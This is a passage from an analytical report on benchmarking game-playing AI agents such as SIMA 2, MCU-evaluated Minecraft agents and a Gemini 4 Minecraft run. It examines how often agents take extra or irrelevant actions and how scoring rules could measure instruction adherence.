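| SIMA 2, ASKA | Screen text, pixels and key presses | None for actions before completion; possibly a limit on actions afterwards |
| SIMA 2, Minecraft | Simulator state | None described |

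SIMA 2's human raters watched videos from six games, all of which it was trained on, so neither their judgement nor the 2024 rule against irrelevant first actions could have affected its held-out scores. The newer requirements, that text persist and that the agent hold still, apply to automatically scored tasks that *SIMA 2* doesn't identify, so some of those tasks could be in ASKA. Requiring text to persist makes little sense for the Minecraft tasks, because they are scored from the game's internal state.

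The older tests were thus stricter about what an agent did before completing the task, which may have been unfair to the zero-shot agents. An expert judge who saw an agent new to the game try the wrong menu could easily call that action irrelevant. The zero-shot scores in the commercial games may therefore understate how often those agents completed their tasks. SIMA 2's held-out scores have the opposite weakness, because an agent in ASKA or Minecraft could do almost anything before achieving the requested result, provided it finished in time.

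Both problems can be solved without a new game. People could watch the existing ASKA recordings and label each action the agent took before completing the task as a required step, part of a reasonable search or something unrelated. Labeling human players' first attempts the same way would show how much searching a newcomer needs, which is a better basis for comparison than an expert's direct route.

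### Newer agents in unfamiliar games

When Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, it gave a small group of academics and game developers early access, but none of them appears to have published a test of the agent in further games. Google DeepMind's own best-known result since then is the defeat of Minecraft's dragon by agents running on Gemini 4 Argon. That was a different sort of test, because the agents wrote programs to pursue one broad goal. According to Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore*, they were general-purpose coding agents with no scripts prepared for the game, and they started without a pre-explored map or working portals. The result shows that a current model can cope with a long game without special training for it.

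Other teams' agents have progressed much further than 20 minutes into unfamiliar games using keyboard and mouse. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on over 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. It completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion to the role-playing game Cyberpunk 2077, after training on the base game but not the expansion. The controls and menus were therefore presumably familiar, which makes this an easier step than SIMA 2's move to ASKA. The agent also made hours of progress in entirely new games, including Honkai: Star Rail.

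Zou finds that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck, and that the recurring failures suggest problems with memory and with learning from recent experience. That fits SIMA 2's poor exploration, since an agent that forgets where it has looked will search badly. But story progress measures only completion. A player can finish a story after any number of detours, and the game decides what comes next, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would drop the story if a user asked for something else.

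*NitroGen* (2026) is even further from a test of adherence. It presents a model that chooses its actions from images and was trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher than that of models trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 to about 30 percent. The result is evidence that playing skills transfer between games, but not that instruction adherence does.

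*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) keeps the instructions. A coding agent writes small games on request, each with a set of tasks, a script that demonstrates them and a check that reads the game's internal state. Each game must pass five audits, and the coding agent gets up to three rounds to repair a game that fails. The researchers trained a playing agent on these games, then tested it without further training in the shooter environment ViZDoom and in OmniGameArena, which uses a commercial game engine.

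Scripted demonstrations leave out the extra actions that human players make from habit, such as fidgeting or checking the map. Generated games could also make adherence easier to score. The software that writes a task such as "open the red door" has a record of every object in the world, so it could also list the objects the agent may change and fail any episode in which something else moves. People could then test an agent trained with these checks in an unfamiliar commercial game, watching for the extra actions that were penalised in training.

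## How often agents take extra, irrelevant or wrong actions

Neither SIMA report gives a figure for how often the agents do something nobody asked for, and readers can't calculate one from the success rates. The closest figure comes from MCU, a Minecraft benchmark that scores unnecessary actions separately from task progress. Its average scores imply that the agents tested lost marks for such actions in at least two thirds of episodes.

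### The range that SIMA's scores allow

In the No Man's Sky comparison with people, SIMA's strict success rate was 34 percent. The other 66 percent mixes two kinds of episode: those in which SIMA never completed the task, and those in which it completed the task after doing something irrelevant. If *c* is the completion rate and *s* is the strict success rate, the share of episodes that failed only because of an irrelevant first action is

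$$e = c - s$$

Abi Raad and colleagues report SIMA's success rate, 34 percent, but not its completion rate, which would also count attempts where it did the task but took irrelevant actions. The completion rate could be anything from 34 to 100 percent, so irrelevant actions might explain anywhere from none to all of SIMA's failures, or 0 to 66 percent of its attempts.

The same subtraction gives a range of 0 to 40 percent for the human experts and 0 to 89 percent for the agent without language. The true figure for the experts is probably above zero, because the researchers attribute some of the human failures to unnecessary behaviour.

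Neither zero nor 66 percent is a plausible figure for SIMA. A figure of 66 percent would mean that SIMA could complete every task in the set, but the researchers acknowledge that it still lacks many skills. Zero would mean that it never copied any of the detours that players took. These arguments don't show where between the two the figure lies.

The 65 percent reported for SIMA 2 mixes several scoring rules, so it can't serve as a starting point for estimating how often the agent takes extra, irrelevant or wrong actions. The appendices to *SIMA 2* do not break down failures by cause.

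### A second score for the same videos

The missing number is a lenient score for the same recordings, one that passes every episode in which the agent completed the task. The lenient score minus the strict score is *e*. In this invented example, judges scored 100 of an agent's episodes both ways.

| | Irrelevant action first | No irrelevant action first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 16 | 34 | 50 |
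| Not completed | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The strict score is 34 percent and the lenient score is 50 percent, so 16 percent of episodes failed only because of the rule. These episodes make up 24 percent of the failures (16/66) and 32 percent of the completed episodes (16/50).

The subtraction leaves out the 20 episodes in which the agent did something irrelevant and never completed the task. In some of them, the irrelevant action may have used up the time the agent needed. Depending on how many episodes failed this way, irrelevant actions explain between 24 and 55 percent of the failures. To count these episodes, judges would have to note irrelevant actions in every recording, including those of failed attempts.

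The same judge should give both the strict and the lenient verdicts. If separate panels gave them, any disagreement about what counts as completion would affect the difference between the scores. With 100 recordings, the 95 percent confidence interval around 16 percent runs from about 10 to 24 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish an agent that often strays from one that rarely does.

None of this requires new gameplay. If the clips average 20 seconds, five judges could each rewatch 300 of them in just over eight hours of combined viewing time.

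### A separate score for unnecessary actions in Minecraft

MCU's judge, GPT-4o, scores task progress and action control separately. For action control, Zheng and colleagues tell it to look for useless and redundant actions, such as wandering aimlessly, arranging blocks for no purpose, and repeatedly clicking on inventory items without using them. When the task is to decorate a tree, destroying the tree is another example.

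This definition covers the whole episode, including what the agent does after finishing the task. It captures most of the deviations described in the opening section of this report, but combines them in one number. A separate efficiency score also penalises unnecessary repetition, so some behaviour counts twice.

Zheng and colleagues checked the judge against 20 expert Minecraft players, who rated single videos and compared pairs of attempts at the same task. The judge predicted which attempt the players would prefer with an F1 score of 96 for action control and 84 for task progress (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100). This test used only pairs in which a player had a clear preference, which made it easier.

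For individual videos, the judge's action control scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the players' scores, almost as high as the 0.78 for task progress. A correlation of 0.76 means the judge's scores account for a little over half of the variation in the players' scores. However, the judge receives only one frame every 1.5 seconds, so it can miss brief detours.

The table shows average scores on MCU-Turbo, a standard set of 100 tasks drawn from the benchmark. STEVE-1 and JARVIS-VLA (a vision-language model trained to play Minecraft) receive text instructions, but the two versions of VPT do not. Both versions of VPT learned by copying people, and one was trained further with rewards for obtaining diamonds. Hard mode adds distractors and more complicated surroundings.

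| Agent | Progress, simple | Action control, simple | Progress, hard | Action control, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 31.4% | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| VPT, copying people | 29.1% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 21.7% |
| VPT, rewarded for diamonds | 25.9% | 26.2% | 21.0% | 20.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 25.6% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 22.3% |

These percentages are average scores. Each episode scores between 0 and 1, so the share of episodes with full marks can't be higher than the average. If every episode counts equally, STEVE-1's average of 31.9 percent means that at least 68.1 percent of its episodes fell short of full marks. Across the four agents, this minimum runs from 68 to 74 percent in simple mode and from 77 to 79 percent in hard mode. The true share could be as high as 100 percent, if every episode had a few unnecessary actions.

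Some of these episodes may contain no extra actions. The judge is instructed to give a zero when the agent's behaviour has nothing to do with the criterion, so an agent that stands still might score zero for action control. The judge also makes mistakes. The minimum is therefore a count of episodes that the judge marked down for any reason.

### Whether action control is separate from competence

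In the table, each agent's action control score is within 2.2 percentage points of its task progress score. This may be because agents that make more progress also take fewer unnecessary actions. But the judge's scores on both scales could also reflect a single overall impression of each video. If the expert players scored the videos the same way, their scores would agree with the judge's on both scales even if neither the players nor the judge had checked for unnecessary actions.

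Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the scores measure different things. They tested GROOT, an agent that takes its goal from a reference video, on six tasks, with ten episodes per task in each mode.

| Task | Progress, simple | Action control, simple | Progress, hard | Action control, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
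| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Make a cake | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The bed task shows the largest gap. In simple mode the bed stands directly in front of the agent on an empty plain, and the agent only has to right-click it. GROOT made most of the possible progress, but its action control score of 0.40 means that at least six of the ten episodes did not get full marks. If the benchmark reported only progress, this task would look like one of GROOT's best skills.

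In hard mode, the agent and the bed are both inside a house. GROOT sometimes opened a chest instead of using the bed, or walked out of the house. Opening the chest is acting on the wrong target and leaving the house may be wandering, but the scores don't distinguish them. Carving a pumpkin has the opposite pattern, with better action control than progress. An agent can get that result by staying on the task but failing to complete it.

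VPT's scores are a stronger reason for doubt. VPT is not given the task, yet the action control score of the version trained to imitate people was 91 percent of STEVE-1's in simple mode and 96 percent in hard mode. By comparison, SIMA's success rate in No Man's Sky was about three times that of the agent without language.

MCU's task setup may explain some of this. A language model prepares each starting situation, with instructions to supply all the necessary tools and place creatures and objects within four blocks of the player. An agent holding a sword next to a sheep will probably attack the sheep, whether or not it was told to. The setup usually includes a few unneeded items too, but there is often still one obvious thing to do. Testing an agent with several instructions from the same starting situation, as Abi Raad and colleagues recommend for SIMA, would show how much its actions depend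 on the instruction.

STEVE-1 may also follow its instructions poorly. Lifshitz and colleagues found that its behaviour depends heavily on how prompts are worded, and MCU's task descriptions differ from the prompts they tuned. The published averages are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the first.

In a set of 35 tasks, the version of VPT trained on diamond rewards scored 0.90, twice STEVE-1's score, for making a crafting table from scratch, which is an early step towards diamonds. For collecting dirt, it scored 0.35 to STEVE-1's 0.85. An agent that pursued diamonds whatever the task could produce this pattern, and its high crafting-table score would then not be evidence that it followed instructions.

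Zheng and colleagues found that even an agent trained for a single task got distracted. They used reinforcement learning to train it to hunt sheep in up to ten million different starting situations. The agent didn't learn to turn around and look when a sheep appeared behind it, and often went after other objects instead. These extra actions came from poor searching, so telling the agent to ignore other objects would not have helped it find the sheep.

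### Broad goals and self-chosen steps

The actions required to sleep in a bed are fairly easy to list, but required actions are harder to list when the user gives a broad goal and the agent chooses the steps.

In one demonstration, Gemini Pro instructs SIMA 2 to build a campfire from a diagram supplied by a user. Gemini Pro works out the steps and keeps a running summary, because the task lasts longer than the video it can process at once. The combined system gathers wood and stone, gets its hammer ready, opens the build menu, selects the campfire and places it. All of these actions are necessary for building a campfire, but a judge would have had to fail most of them if the instruction had been "collect stone".

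A system with two models can also depart from its instructions at two levels. In this invented example, the user still wants a campfire, which needs stone but no berries.

| Gemini Pro's instruction | What SIMA 2 does | Serves the user's goal | Follows the instruction it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect stone | Collects stone | Yes | Yes |
| Collect stone | Picks berries | No | No |
| Pick berries | Picks berries | No | Yes |
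| Pick berries | Collects stone | Yes | No |

In the third row, SIMA 2 follows its instructions exactly, and the error comes from Gemini Pro. A user sees the same berry-picking in the second and third rows, but a developer would have to fix a different model in each. Developers therefore need a log of the instructions passed between the models, as well as a screen recording, to tell which model to fix.

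Many goals can also be reached in several valid ways. Zheng and colleagues point out that a Minecraft player can get wool by killing sheep, crafting it from string or trading with villagers. None of the three is necessary, so a judge who allowed only indispensable actions would fail all of them. A better test is whether the agent could still have reached the result if it had skipped the step and done everything else. By that test, trading for wool when the agent already has enough is an extra action, and so is collecting 40 logs for a campfire that needs two.

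This test can't settle every case. If an agent gets enough wool from sheep and then enough again from a villager, each step looks unnecessary as long as the other is kept, although the agent needed one of them. A judge could count the second step as extra because the agent already had its wool. Users may also care which route the agent takes. Someone who keeps sheep will probably object to the agent getting wool from them, even though it works.

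For some goals, researchers can list the necessary steps in advance. The SIMA 2 team published a diagram of the minimum a player must collect and build in ASKA to summon the first villager. Researchers could use it to help count the things an agent made that weren't required. Judges would still have to allow for actions that keep the character alive, such as eating.

Creative tasks have no such list. MCU gives marks for creative attempts, such as adding furniture when building a house. Because a house doesn't need furniture, adding it could raise the creativity score but lower the action control score. STEVE-1 scored 36.5 percent for action control on tasks that a program can check and 26.2 percent on creative ones. The agent may have strayed more on creative tasks, or the judge may have had less clear criteria for what they allowed.

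In another demonstration, SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro play a guessing game in which the user thinks of an object in the world and answers the agent's questions. The user gives no instructions about actions, so the agent decides where to go and what to ask. A judge could call a question wasted if its answer could not narrow down the possibilities, but most walks around the area would be defensible. When the user gives a goal that is unclear, SIMA 2 can ask what they mean, which gives both the agent and the judge a more specific instruction to work from.

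The share of episodes with an extra action is also less useful for longer tasks, because it rises with the number of steps even when the agent's error rate stays the same. For example, an agent with a 5 percent chance of a detour at each step would take at least one detour in 10 percent of two-step tasks and 64 percent of 20-step tasks. A rate per step, or the share of time spent on detours, would allow a fairer comparison.

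### The Gemini 4 Minecraft run

Defeating Minecraft's dragon, as Google DeepMind's agents did in October 2026, is an extreme case of a broad goal. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that the four agents played on Easy difficulty, coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory, and wrote 2,783 programs during the 27-hour run.

Faldor and colleagues divide the run into thirteen steps, from bare hands to the dragon, and report which agent reached each one first. This shows how the team progressed, but not how much of the 27 hours it spent on unnecessary actions.

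The team's 605 deaths, on average about one per agent every 11 minutes, don't measure how many extra actions the agents took. An agent may die while doing what the goal requires, such as fighting a creature for an item it needs, or spend an hour on a pointless building without being hurt. Not every abandoned program is an extra action either, because the agents had to debug their own code and an abandoned program may have been a failed attempt at a necessary step.

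Unnecessary actions are also harder to identify when four agents work together. If two of them each make a pickaxe, the second may be a needless duplicate, a spare in case someone dies, or a tool for work in another place. A judge would need the chat and the shared memory to tell which, since these could show whether the agents had agreed to make two or neither knew what the other was doing.

The programs would, however, be easier to audit than SIMA's key presses. Each agent wrote a new program only about every two and a half minutes, and reviewers can tell from code that calls for mining iron what the agent was trying to do, even if it failed. They could draw 200 programs at random and label each one as necessary for the dragon, a reasonable precaution, a failed attempt at something useful, or unrelated. If 20 were unrelated, they would estimate that 10 percent of all the programs were,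 with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 15 percent.

Such a figure would describe one run towards one goal. It also couldn't be compared directly with a rate for SIMA, because one program can contain hundreds of movements and the agents controlled the character through code, not a keyboard and mouse. They therefore couldn't take extra actions by pressing the wrong key, such as opening the wrong menu.
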